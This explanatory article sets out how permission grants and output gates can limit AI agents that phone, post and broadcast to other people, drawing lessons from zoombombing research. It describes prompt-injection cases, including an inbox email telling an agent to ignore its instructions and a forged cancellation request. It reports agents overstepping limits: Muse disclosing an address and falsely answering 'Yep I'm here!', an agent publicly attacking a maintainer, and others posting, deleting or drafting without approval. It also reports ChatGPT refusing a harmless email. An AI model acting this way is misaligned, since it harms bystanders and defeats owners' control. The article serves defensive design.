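# Permissions for AI Agents That Speak, Call, Post and Broadcast to Other People

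## What it means for an AI agent to speak into a shared space

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out by operating other programs. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy paper from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines an agent by a loop in which the model plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person. Chatbots run on the same kind of language model, as Grantham-Philips (2026) explained for the Associated Press in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*. A chatbot answers and then waits for its user, but the loop lets an agent act while its user is looking elsewhere.

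Much of what agents do affects only the user, but an output reaches other people. It is anything an agent causes them to hear, see or receive, such as a call, message, post, announcement or alert. It arrives in a shared space, meaning a room, meeting, chat, feed, phone network or broadcast channel that people other than the agent's owner also use. Permissions for outputs are rules for what an agent may send there, to whom, how often, and when a person has to agree first.

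Most people know software permissions from their phones, where an app asks to use the camera and the user decides, bearing most of the risk of a bad choice. When an AI agent asks to speak or post, one person still grants the permission, but other people hear or read the result.

### Owner, recipient, bystander

Suppose a community centre has an AI agent that controls the speakers in a hall that usually holds 60 people, a phone line, a chat with 400 members, and a public page with 5,000 followers. One afternoon, the manager types that tonight's dance class will start at seven instead of six, and asks the agent to let people know.

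The centre is the owner, the person or organisation the agent acts for. The manager gives instructions for the owner but is not the owner, which matters once several staff can type requests. The recipients are the people the output is meant for, here the dancers. A bystander is anyone the output reaches who did not set the agent up and may not have agreed to hear from it.

These roles overlap. A dancer who gets the message is both a recipient and a bystander, while a chess player who hears it over the hall speakers is only a bystander. When they joined, the 400 chat members agreed to hear from the centre, but many of them probably never considered that software would write to them in the centre's name.

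### The path of an output

Between the manager's sentence and the dancers' ears lie six stages, and a permission could apply at each of them.

1. The request. Here a manager types it, but a timetable or an incoming message can start an agent just as well. The workspace agents in OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) can run on a schedule or pick up requests in the workplace chat service Slack as they come in. The check at this stage is whether this person or event may ask for an output at all.

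2. The model's decision. "Let people know" leaves nearly everything open, so the model picks the channel, the wording and the moment. The harness, Anthropic's word for the instructions and guardrails under which a model operates, can narrow the choice, for instance with an instruction to keep the hall speakers silent during exams. The model may still misread such an instruction.

3. The tool call. This is a structured request by which an agent makes other software act. For the dance class it might name the chat as the channel, all members as the audience, and the text to post. At this stage the output first exists in a form that ordinary software can inspect, and it has not yet left the owner's systems.

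4. The sending service. The chat platform, email provider or phone company can check whether the account has the right to post there, and can refuse to carry too many messages.

5. The device or network. An amplifier can have a volume limit and a speaker a mute switch. A phone can silence unknown callers.

6. The people. They can hang up, leave the chat or walk out of the hall. This protects them from the next output, since the present one has already arrived.

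The best place for the main check is between the tool call and the sending service. An output gate is software at this point, outside the AI model, that compares each output with the owner's grants. A grant is a recorded permission that specifies which agent may use which channel, for whom, for what purpose, how often and until when. The gate passes the output, holds it for a person to review, or blocks it. For example, if the centre has granted chat posts about timetable changes, the gate passes the message to the dancers. It won't send the message to the hall speakers unless a grant covers them, even if the model had good reasons for choosing them.

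One reason to put the gate outside the model is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text or sound from an outside source as an instruction. Anthropic gives the example of an email in a user's inbox that tells the agent to ignore its instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. A vulnerable model might comply. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such attacks and monitors for them, but says its combined safeguards are no guarantee. An agent that listens to a phone line or a meeting could also receive a hostile instruction as speech.

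*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares ways to enforce rules against an agent. It surveys 21 proposed systems that let individual users set permissions, and it tests five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some systems catch violations with ordinary code, some have a second AI model review the first, and some leave each decision to the user. The survey counts enforcement by non-AI code or by the user as deterministic, and 12 of the 21 systems enforce their rules this way. An AI reviewer is less predictable, and attackers who adapt to it can get past it. None of the 21 systems fully combines deterministic enforcement, formally precise rules and little effort for the user, so somebody has to write the grants.

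In May and June 2026, the commercial agents tended either to prompt the user frequently or to rely on an AI reviewer that the user could barely see into or control. Companies can buy something closer to a gate, such as Presence, OpenAI's managed platform for business agents. OpenAI says Presence includes tools to define policies and permissions and to involve people when a case needs human judgement, though the exact features vary by deployment. Plain code seems well suited to checking outputs, because a program can compare a channel, a recipient list and a count with a record.

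The gate still has limits. Purpose is harder to check than a recipient list because the agent itself fills in the purpose, and a rule about timetable posts can't detect a false post saying that a class has moved. The gate also works only if the agent can't reach the channel any other way. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. When an agent publishes by clicking a button on a web page, a gate has much less to inspect in the mouse click than in a request that names the channel and includes the text.

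Public warning systems already use a similar gateway. In the United States, the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS) stands between the officials who may send emergency alerts and the radio stations and mobile networks that carry them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Alerts*.

### Why sending differs from reading and drafting

An AI agent can read, draft and send a message within minutes. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a "dot", one of the personal agents the company launched in September 2026. The dot found that an early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. Until the dot sent the invoice, the tester could have deleted the draft without the publication ever knowing about it.

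Companies make a similar distinction between reading and acting. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that Dots use read-only tools for unprompted background research, while a user's custom rules can require approval for particular actions or block them. Anthropic describes a user who always lets Claude read a calendar but wants to approve each invitation before it goes out.

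Once an agent sends a message or makes a call, other people have to deal with it. In *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, Loosemore (2026) warns organisations that agents able to make calls could vastly increase demand on their phone lines. He offers no figures, and he thinks British services probably have a few years to prepare. But a call that costs the agent's owner almost nothing still occupies a person at the other end.

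That person also cannot uninstall the agent. When a Muse agent, Meta's rival to dots, messaged a marketplace buyer without its owner's knowledge, the owner could disconnect it from his apps afterwards, but the buyer could not. Messages also can't be taken back once people have heard them. The centre's manager can delete a wrong chat post, perhaps before most members see it, but a wrong announcement in the hall has reached everyone by the time the manager notices.

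The line between reading and sending should not be too sharp, because reading can also harm other people and some outputs do a great deal of good. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that an agent reading its user's inbox also reads what friends and family wrote, whether or not they agreed to it. Loosemore asks whether a service might have to accept an agent's call as a reasonable adjustment, the term in British equality law for a change that removes a disadvantage for disabled people. A rule against all agent calls would take away an option for people who cannot easily use a phone. Reading therefore needs its own limits, and sending needs a check that allows for approval.

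### The channels agents control in late 2026

Consumers can already use AI agents to make phone calls. Muse calls US businesses for paying subscribers, and Grok Bot can call consenting individuals, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*.

OpenAI's product team built a workspace agent that answers employees' questions in Slack channels without waiting for anyone to address it. *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that dots work with Slack and Microsoft Teams and will later be available by text message, but this mainly describes how owners talk to their own agents. A permission system has to distinguish an agent's replies to its owner in a private thread from its posts to a whole channel, because both may pass through the same connection.

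Workspace agents can also send email, and OpenAI lets the owner require approval before they do. The company's sales team is more cautious and has its agent draft follow-up messages, which wait in a salesperson's inbox.

MeetGeek offers a voice agent that joins Zoom calls booked through a scheduling link, and the owner doesn't have to be there. According to MeetGeek's *What Is an AI Voice Agent*, these agents can speak, listen and follow instructions on Zoom, Google Meet and Microsoft Teams, and one user can run several meetings at once. UC Today's *Otter Revolutionises Meetings With AI Agent That Speaks Up During Calls* describes a comparable product from the transcription company Otter, a voice-activated agent that answers questions during live meetings.

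Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run real businesses, gave Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok an internet radio station each, with $20 and an instruction to develop a personality and turn a profit. The agents chose the music, spoke between songs, replied to people on the social network X and took listeners' calls. Between the public launch on 14 May and 7 July 2026, the four stations gathered about 27,600 listening hours, according to Shimabukuro (2026), an article written with ChatGPT's help that draws on Andon's own reports. That is an average of about 21 listeners at a time across all four stations. Some listeners still manipulated the stations. One paid Grok's station a dollar and got 131 mentions as a sponsor. Others coaxed Gemini into playing a Nazi marching song, for which it later apologised on air. Shimabukuro compares these episodes to prompt injection, which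 seems fair because people with no authority over the stations changed what they broadcast.

Room speakers have no equally clear example. Smart speakers in homes can play announcements on request, but there is no known, publicly documented product in which an agent decides for itself what to announce in a hall, shop or station, though someone has probably tried it.

No known AI agent issues official emergency alerts by itself. Generative AI has been used to help draft them. In *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, Snair, Miller and Erwin apply it to the wording of warnings, which officials often fill with jargon and unclear advice. Public bodies keep the right to send alerts. The FCC, the US communications regulator, describes a system open to the President and thousands of federal, state, Tribal, territorial and local authorities.

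### Four properties of a channel

These channels differ in their reach (how many people one output gets to), how much the output interrupts people, whether the sender can withdraw it, and whether people can opt out. The entries below describe typical cases, and particular services differ.

| Channel | Reach of one output | Interruption | Withdrawal | Opting out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | Usually one person | High: the phone rings and someone must respond | None | Hang up, block the number |
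| Text and chat | One person to a whole group | Medium: a notification | Partial: many chats allow deletion, text messages rarely do | Mute, block or leave |
| Email | One person to a mailing list | Low | Very little after delivery | Filter or unsubscribe |
| Public post | Followers and anyone who finds it | Low | Deletion, though copies may remain | Unfollow or block |
| Meeting audio | Everyone on the call | High: other speakers have to stop | None, and a recording may keep it | Leave, or ask the host to remove the agent |
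| Room speakers | Everyone within earshot | High | None | Leave the room |
| Broadcast | Everyone tuned in | Medium: it interrupts a programme they chose | None once aired | Switch off |
| Emergency alert | Potentially every phone in an area | Very high | A correction only | Depends on the type of alert |

Emergency alerts are an extreme case by almost every measure. The Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* explains that IPAWS authenticates a single message and distributes it across radio, television and mobile phones at once. PolicyRisk's *Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA)* says that the alert takes over a phone's screen with a distinctive buzzing tone, and that Americans can opt out of alerts about missing children and imminent threats but not presidential alerts.

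Everyday channels that reach more people can also be easier to ignore and correct. One post on the community centre's page can reach more than eighty times as many people as one announcement in the hall. But a follower can scroll past the post and the centre can correct it, while the 60 people in the hall have to stop talking and listen, and can opt out only by leaving. A rule based on reach alone would restrict posts on the page but not announcements over the hall's loudspeakers.

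The reach figures are also less exact than they look. Some of the 400 chat members will have muted the chat, and many of the 5,000 followers will never see a given post, while people who don't follow the account may see it. The gate can get the size of the chat from the platform, but somebody has to tell it whether the hall is empty or in use for a dance class or a funeral tea. A phone call reaches one person, but an agent can place hundreds of calls.

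For the Thursday class, a message in the chat would send one notification each to most of the dancers and to several hundred people who do not dance. An announcement over the hall speakers would reach only people who have already arrived. Calling the dancers one by one would disturb nobody else, but a call interrupts each of them more than a chat message would, and the assistant may not have permission to use the list of phone numbers it would need.

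## Deciding what an agent may say, where and to whom

The centre's assistant may phone the dancers only if its grants allow it, and somebody has to write those grants before the agent proposes its first call. A tool's name often reveals little about what the tool does to other people, so the obvious approach of listing the agent's tools and switching each one on or off can be unreliable. A calendar tool called "update event" seems private, but in many calendars it also emails every guest. A tool called "run workflow" does whatever someone has put in the workflow.

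Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a way to write rules about consequences instead. Yan sorts tools along three dimensions. Action type is what a tool can do, such as read, delete, send, spend or control something in the physical world, and one tool can have several types. Data sensitivity marks tools that handle health, financial, location, identity or personal-communication data. Externality separates actions that stay within the user's environment from actions that also affect other people, money or the physical world. The dimensions are separate because a harmless kind of action can involve sensitive data, as when a tool only reads a bank record.

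A single permission to "send" is too broad for an agent's outputs. Replying to someone who has just written is a smaller step than writing first, a notice to a group differs from a public statement about a named person, and a promise can bind the owner. An agent can do nearly all of these things with the same chat tool, so the owner needs rules that apply to each output rather than to the tool.

### What a grant records

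A grant for outputs needs about nine fields. Some are easy for an output gate to check and others are not.

| Field | What the owner decides | What the gate can check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Which agent may send, and whose requests it may act on | The agent's account and the login behind the request |
| Channel | Where the output may appear | The destination in the tool call |
| Recipients | Which people or groups it may reach | The addresses, and the size of a group |
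| Purpose | What the output is for | Mostly the agent's own description, which is weak evidence |
| Facts it may disclose | What it may reveal about the owner and others | Known items such as a phone number, if the wording is predictable |
| Commitments it may make | Prices, bookings, refunds, appointments | Amounts and dates, if they have their own fields |
| Hours | When it may send | The clock |
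| Volume | How much it may send | A counter |
| Expiry | When the permission ends | The date |

Owners will probably forget most often to set permissions for the facts an agent may share and the commitments it may make, because phone permissions include nothing like them. These permissions are also hard to check in free text, because an agent can describe where somebody lives without writing the address, or conclude a sale by writing "sure, thirty is fine".

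If a template lets the agent fill in only a class, a date and a time, ordinary code can check each entry. The owner can also withhold a fact from the agent. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reports that Meta's Muse agent uses passwords from secure storage without seeing them. A home address could be handled the same way, with the agent writing a placeholder and the gate inserting the address once the owner had agreed to a visit.

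An expiry date ends a permission even if everybody has forgotten it. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 systems in their survey clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Commercial products generally do better, but Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw access to a folder inside the app of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. A new session started without the permission, but an old one still had it when reopened.

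Several rules often match the same output. Yan's software then applies the strictest one, so "never" overrides "ask", and "ask" overrides "allow". Suppose the centre allows chat posts about class changes and forbids any post that names a child. A chat post saying that nine-year-old Mia has moved to the Thursday class matches both rules, so the gate blocks it.

This helps an owner who adds rules over several months, because a new "allow" can't cancel an older "ask" or "never" that covers the same output. The new "allow" can still let through outputs that no earlier rule covered, so the owner should word it narrowly. Exceptions take more work, though, because a narrow "allow" can't override a broad "never", so the owner has to rewrite the broad rule.

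Yan's software prompts the user when no rule matches, or when the classification fails or has low confidence. For hall speakers or a public page, an owner could reasonably choose a stricter default that blocks anything no grant covers.

### Letting a model label the tools

Labelling tools by hand gets harder when the list keeps changing. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside services, and new tools can appear while the agent is working. Yan built a program that sits between the agent and those services. When a tool first appears, the program has an AI model label it by consequence and stores the labels. It then applies the user's rules whenever the agent calls the tool.

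To test the labelling, Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers and selected 120, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently labelled all 120. They agreed closely, scoring 0.88 and 0.89 on scales where 1 is perfect agreement, so the categories seem clear enough for people to use. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 for the test.

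On those 100 tools, the model's action labels matched the human ones exactly in 69.0% of cases. It got the main action right in 90.0%, though it sometimes missed or added a secondary label. Its externality label, which matters most for outputs, matched the human one in 86.9%.

Simpler methods did worse. Across all 120 tools, matching keywords in names and descriptions identified the main action for 78.3% but the full set of actions for only 43.3%. The model identified the full set for 72.5%, though that figure includes the 20 tools Yan used for tuning. Names and descriptions therefore indicate a tool's main job fairly well but its side effects poorly. For an owner worried about outputs, the side effects are often the problem, as with the calendar that emails its guests.

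Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. If an agent had ten tools that could send messages, a 14% miss rate would leave one or two of them unblocked, and the agent could send a message with just one. The test set was harder than an average set of tools, so the miss rate may be lower in ordinary use.

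Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. Asking a person about uncertain cases helps only when the model gives those cases low confidence scores, and only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. Yan also had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, and the action labels for five of them changed between runs. Ten clear tools got the same labels every time.

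A deeper problem is that the model labels a tool using only its developer's description. Nobody verifies these descriptions centrally, and Yan did not test misleading ones or ones containing a prompt injection. The model also labels the tool rather than each call, so it can't distinguish a message to the manager from a message to 400 members. Yan wants such labels to support deterministic enforcement, not replace it.

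The manager of a community centre with four channels can avoid most of these problems by labelling the channels by hand in an afternoon. A model would still be useful for finding channels that nobody had thought of as channels. An owner with hundreds of tools will need the model's help, and should have a person check the label on every tool that the model marks as harmless but that can reach the outside world.

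### From a user's wishes to an enforced rule

Even a well-chosen category has to become a rule that software can apply. Michael and Roesner trace how this happens in their 21 systems, from what the user specifies, to the rule the system derives, to how the system enforces it.

Six systems let people write their wishes in ordinary language, and five offer a fixed menu, such as "always", "once" or "never". One offers both. Three use security labels that mark data as public or private. Two accept structured rules, which come closest to the grants described here, and one lets users write their own code. In the remaining five, an AI model predicts suitable permissions from the request and its context without asking the user.

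Systems differ in how they derive a policy from the user's choices. Nine can use the choices as given, and two translate them by a fixed procedure. Others use an AI model, which compiles the user's text into a formal policy or guesses the policy outright. If a manager writes "don't bother people late", the system has to turn "late" into a time. If it sets the cutoff at midnight, it could enforce that rule flawlessly and still let the agent phone members at 11 p.m. The manager should therefore see the finished rule before it takes effect.

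Twelve of the 21 systems are designed to reduce user effort. Of these, five also enforce their rules deterministically and two specify them formally, but none does both. AC4A and Prudentia come closest to combining all three properties, but AC4A lacks a concrete formal definition of its rules and Prudentia prompts the user too often. None of the 21 systems comes with a proof that its enforcement software works correctly.

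Another difficulty in a shared space is that several people may give the agent orders. GuardAgent is the only system in the survey that accounts for malicious users among several who share an agent. Michael and Roesner give the example of a customer service agent, which has to help many people without letting any one of them decide what it may do. A community centre's assistant takes requests from staff and questions from callers, so it needs the same protection.

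The commercial agents were simpler, and all but ChatGPT's agent mode offered a fixed menu. The Claude chatbot's menu offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. A menu like that has no fields for recipients, hours or commitments. An owner who wants those fields in mid-2026 would have to build a gate that includes them or buy one separately.

### Code, a second model or the user

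Fixed code gives the same answer even if the agent is confused, under attack or persuasive, and the owner can read the rule behind it. However, it needs exact rules and can't interpret a message. For example, it can count the recipients of an apology but can't determine whether the centre owes them one.

A second AI model can read for meaning, so it might notice that a friendly reply promises a refund, or that a post about the timetable also insults a teacher. But attackers can adapt to the model, and owners may not know when it is making the decision. Michael and Roesner set Claude to "Needs approval" and watched it create an email draft without asking them. The log marked the request as needing no approval, and Claude explained that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. This is a mild case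 because nobody outside receives a draft, but a user who has chosen "Needs approval" can reasonably expect to be asked.

ChatGPT made the opposite mistake. When the researchers asked it to send an email imitating a common prompt injection, it refused on safety grounds, although its own user had made the request. That refusal blocked a harmless email, whereas a reviewing model that wrongly loosens a rule for outputs can let strangers receive a message that nobody approved. A sensible arrangement lets the reviewing model hold or block an output that the code would have passed, but never pass one that the code has stopped.

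Users know things that neither code nor a model can find out, such as whether tonight's funeral party would mind an announcement. But they grant too much when they get too many permission requests, and in Yan's user study a person had approved most of the overreach that got through under standing rules. It therefore makes sense to ask users only when the decision depends on context.

The three methods can work together, and the industry seems to be moving toward combining them. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) sorts protections into layers, which run from the model to its guardrails, harness and tools.

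### A keyboard sale with too few limits

A product can have a gate and still send the wrong thing, as Muse did. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day as an experiment. Without his knowledge, Muse accepted a low offer for a keyboard, gave the buyer his home address and agreed to a pickup (Sataua, 2026, *Meta Muse AI agent shares man's home address with Facebook Marketplace buyer*).

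*Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a screenshot Robb posted of Muse's own summary of the evening. According to that summary, the buyer reached the building at about 9:15 and sent several messages. At 9:27 Muse replied "Yep I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb wasn't available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. The buyer had driven half an hour for nothing, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users*.

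Meta and Robb disagree about the permission. David Singleton of the Muse team said the company had consistently found in similar reports that Muse followed direct instructions and asked correctly. Robb replied that Muse asked him about the sale only after the buyer had arrived. Meta later contacted him to discuss what had gone wrong, and he and the buyer made amends.

Muse has something like an output gate. Meta (2026) says that a separate agent called Sentinel runs on the same machine, isolated from Muse at the system level, and that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel checks for an existing policy that authorises whatever is leaving the machine. PPC Land calls it an exit gate rather than a content filter. If Meta's description is accurate, the messages to the buyer went through Sentinel. But Sentinel can only apply the permissions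 it has, so if "handle my listings" counted as permission for any message to a buyer, its policies would not have blocked these.

Narrower permissions would have let Muse answer people who asked about the keyboard and tell them its condition, the asking price and the neighbourhood, but not the address or whether Robb was at home. Muse could have relayed offers to Robb but not accepted any below a minimum, and it would have needed his agreement for every pickup. Robb gave Muse roughly this last rule after the buyer had gone.

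The grant would also have had to cover Muse's next messages, in which it apologised to the buyer from Robb's account and offered to try again another day. Apologising may have been decent, but the offer was a new commitment from an agent that had just broken one. After a serious mistake, a gate should hold further messages to the same person until the owner has read the conversation.

### A code contribution that became a public attack

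In February 2026 an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal AI agents, submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of gatekeeping, as Shambaugh recounted on his own blog.

Permission to contribute code would have covered the submission and replies to comments on it, but not an article about Shambaugh, the maintainer, which used a different channel, addressed the public and served a different purpose. Shambaugh was a bystander and couldn't revoke the agent's access to the blog.

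Harmful posts are harder to stop when the owner has also let the agent post to the blog, perhaps to share notes about its work. The agent could describe an attack on a maintainer as a work note, and a gate that relies on the agent's stated purpose would let it through. A separate rule that holds every post about a named person would stop it, because the strictest rule applies. But code would miss some references to people, particularly those that leave out the name. For an agent that writes freely in public, holding every post for review is safer than trying to list all the harmful ones.

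An agent that posts without permission can do damage even when its tone is polite. Futurism's *Panic Stations* describes an engineer at Meta who used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers had access to sensitive data they weren't authorised to see. The engineer could have checked the answer if the agent had shown it privately. Permission to analyse a question should therefore be separate from permission to post the answer.

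### An instruction that did not last

According to Yan, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told her agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Yue said the agent had lost the instruction to confirm while condensing its history.

That can happen because an AI model works with a limited amount of text at a time. When a long task produces more than fits, many agents replace the older part with a summary. The summary may include the goal of tidying the inbox but leave out the condition attached to it. The model then continues the task with no sign that anything is missing.

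Writing the instruction in capitals or repeating it every hour might make the loss less likely, but the limit would still depend on the agent remembering it. A rule stored in the gate doesn't pass through the summary, so it still applies after a thousand actions. In Yue's case, a gate with an "ask" rule for deletion would have stopped the first deletion and waited for approval, regardless of what the model remembered.

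An owner needs a switch that suspends the agent's grants, so that the gate immediately refuses every further call. If the owner types "stop" into a chat instead, the model has to interpret it like any other text, and the agent may not get to it until after its next action. Emails that an agent has deleted may be recoverable from a backup, but if the agent is sending emails, the switch can protect only the people it has not yet reached.

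### Why reading gives no authority to send

An agent that speaks to other people also receives messages from them, and any email, call or chat message can carry a prompt injection. Michael and Roesner explain that this is difficult to fix inside the model because, for an AI agent, instructions are another form of data, and data often contains instructions. Traditional software largely separates the two, while a language model receives both as text.

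Suppose the centre receives an email, signed with the manager's name, asking the assistant to tell everyone that Saturday's class is cancelled. The message fits the chat grant's channel, recipients and purpose, and may also fall within its permitted hours and volume limit. But the grant covers only requests from staff who have logged in, and this one came from an inbox. If the gate didn't check who made the request, anyone who could write to the centre could message its members through the assistant.

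The gate therefore has to check where a request came from, and it can't rely on the agent for this. The surrounding software has to label text with its origin when it arrives and keep the label attached. Some systems in the survey track labels on data in this way. Others divide the work between models, so that the one reading untrusted text can't use powerful tools. Michael and Roesner note that such separation makes it hard to stay flexible during a task. A simpler version is enough for many small organisations. Once an agent has read outside content during a task, the gate holds any output to people other than the sender until a staff member approves it.

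The assistant can still take its mail into account. If the dance teacher writes that she is ill, that is a good reason to draft a cancellation, which the manager can approve in seconds. A caller who asks when the class starts should get an answer straight away, because the owner has already decided that callers may have such answers. But the caller can't extend that permission by asking the assistant to ring all the other dancers.

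Requests to change the grants need the strictest controls. An agent should be able to propose a new grant, since it may well notice that one is missing, but only an authorised person should be able to create it, through a separate login that the agent can't use. Otherwise, an agent blocked by the gate could grant itself permission.

### The community centre's grants

The centre's manager can now write grants for the assistant. All of them name the same agent and expire at the end of term.

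| Field | Members' chat | Incoming calls | Hall speakers | Public page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Allow | Allow | Ask | Ask |
| Whose requests | Manager or deputy, logged in | The caller, for replies on that call | Manager or deputy, logged in | Manager or deputy, logged in |
| Recipients | The members' group, no private messages | The caller | People in the hall | Anyone |
| Purpose | Changes to classes | Questions about classes | Changes to today's classes | Events and changes to classes |
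| Facts | Class, date, time, room | Class, date, time, room, price | Class, time, room | Class or event, date, time, room, price |
| Commitments | None | Reserve a free place | None | None |
| Hours | 8:00 to 21:00 | Any time | Opening hours, never during exams | 8:00 to 21:00 |
| Volume | Two posts a day | One caller at a time | Two announcements a day | One post a day |

On every channel, the assistant must also never disclose one member's personal details to another person, and it must ask before making any statement about a named individual. Outgoing calls are set to "never" for now because the manager must first find out which dancers gave their phone numbers for this kind of use. The gate holds the passwords for the chat, the page and the speakers, so the assistant can use these channels only through the gate.

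When the manager types that tonight's dance class will start at seven, the assistant fills in a template for the chat with the class, the date and the new time. The gate confirms that the request came from the manager's login and that the chat grant covers it. It also compares the new time with the centre's timetable, and holds the post because the timetable still shows six o'clock, which the manager forgot to change. Once she updates it, the gate passes the post to the chat.

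That comparison catches some false posts that a rule about purpose would miss, such as one where the assistant has misread "seven" as "eleven". It can't catch the error if the manager enters the wrong time in both places.

The assistant also suggests an announcement in the hall for dancers who arrive at six without having seen the chat. The gate holds the announcement and shows the manager the exact words. She refuses because she knows the chess club is playing a tournament there until half past six. The assistant then proposes to phone the dancers, and the gate blocks the calls without asking her. She puts a note on the door instead.

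## Lessons from zoombombing for agents in meetings and group chats

The centre's grants control only its own assistant. Members can bring their own agents to the centre's online meetings, and what those agents say never passes through the centre's gate. The people in the meeting then depend on the host and the controls the meeting software gives the host.

In 2020 many hosts found those controls inadequate. The pandemic had moved classes, seminars and hobby groups online, and uninvited people began joining them to shout abuse or show obscene images. This became known as zoombombing, after the meeting service Zoom. Most agents join meetings to take notes or answer questions, not to disrupt them, but hosts face similar problems because they still need to know whose agent is in the room and be able to silence it.

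### Insiders and outsiders

Ling, Balcı and colleagues (2020), in *A First Look at Zoombombing*, studied posts that invited others to disrupt a meeting. They collected posts with meeting details from January to July 2020: 434 threads on 4chan, an anonymous forum with a history of organised harassment, and 3,510 tweets in English from a random 1% sample of Twitter. Four researchers agreed on definitions and tested them on 20 threads and 20 tweets, and their judgements matched every time. They then divided the remaining threads among themselves, and one of them read the remaining tweets.

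A post counted as a call for disruption only if it came with details of a meeting and clearly invited people to disrupt it. The researchers found 218 such calls, 123 in threads and 95 in tweets. A shorter magazine version, *A First Look at Zoombombing* (2022), gives the total as 223. Many of these calls probably led to no disruption, since 46 of the 100 threads that opened with a call got no reply.

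The researchers also looked for signs that the writer belonged to the meeting, such as the phrase "my teacher", a password, or advice about which name to use. By this test, insiders wrote 86 of the calls on 4chan (70%) and 78 of those on Twitter (82%). Many were probably students, since 91 of the 4chan threads and 56 of the tweets targeted online classes.

The password is the weakest of these signs, because an outsider could have copied it from a public invitation. The insider figure for Twitter may therefore be too high. If passwords were not counted, it would fall to 28% at most, although the figure for 4chan would still be above half.

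A password doesn't stop insiders, who already have it and can pass it on. A waiting room, where the host admits people one by one, works better but takes more of the host's time. The host also sees little more than a name, which anyone can type. In 16 of the calls for zoombombing, the writer told others what name to use.

Outsiders seem to matter more in other settings. In *It was jerks on the Internet being jerks on the Internet*, Ling and Stringhini (2024) interviewed 15 victims of zoombombing about 14 meetings of 5 to 180 people. In eight cases, interviewees said someone had posted the link publicly, often with the password. The two studies covered different groups. The interviewees included researchers, engineers and students but no high school teachers, while Ling and Stringhini think teenagers may be over-represented on forums like 4chan.

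A member who brings an agent to the centre's meeting is an insider too. The agent joins with that member's access, so a password won't keep it out. If the host sees only the name "Anna's notes", she can't tell whether the agent will only take notes or also speak.

### What a unique link can and can't do

Ling and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the only effective defence is a unique link for each participant. Even if several people can use the same link, the host can see whose it was. A stricter link admits only one person at a time, so participants already in the meeting can't let anyone else in with theirs. At the time, only Zoom and Webex offered this. Zoom made participants log in and checked that the link matched the address on the invitation. In the published version, Ling and colleagues add that a link could also expire after one use.

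Calling unique links the "only effective defence" is too strong, though. If a participant gives their link away and stays out of the meeting, someone else may be able to join in their place. An invited participant can also disrupt the meeting. Ling and colleagues concede that unique links make meetings harder to use and aren't always feasible.

For agents, the equivalent is a separate credential, a key or login that identifies one agent to the meeting service. If the centre's assistant joined with the manager's login, nobody could tell from the records which of them had spoken. A separate credential also lets the centre cut off the assistant in the middle of a meeting without locking out the manager.

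The meeting service should also take the label that other people see from the agent's credential. An agent's owner can type any name, but the service can check which credential it admitted and whose it is.

### When hosts tried to stop an intrusion

All 14 hosts in the victim study tried to remove the intruders, but the intruders came back in seven of the meetings. Seven hosts ended the meeting. One of them had set no restrictions, so the intruders reopened the meeting and harassed people who arrived late.

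Six hosts started a new meeting and had to tell everyone where to go. After the attack, the host of a hobby group with 180 people set up a unique link, the safeguard that Ling and colleagues recommend, and at least 20 people gave up trying to join. However, introducing the safeguard in the middle of a crisis was probably the hardest way to do it.

Hosts also had trouble working out whom to remove. One participant, who was new to some of the controls, had to delete drawings and mute people, and there were too many intruders to keep up with. In another meeting, an intruder posted sexist messages under an attendee's name. The host removed the attendee, who couldn't get back in, and the intruder carried on under another name.

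Most of the attacks lasted less than five minutes, but they affected people very differently. A security researcher was "kind of amused" but said she would have felt otherwise at a memorial. An engineer whose name intruders had used felt humiliated and had to explain himself to the group he ran. A panellist targeted by intruders who shouted racist abuse and whispered death threats was surprised that something digital could hurt her so much.

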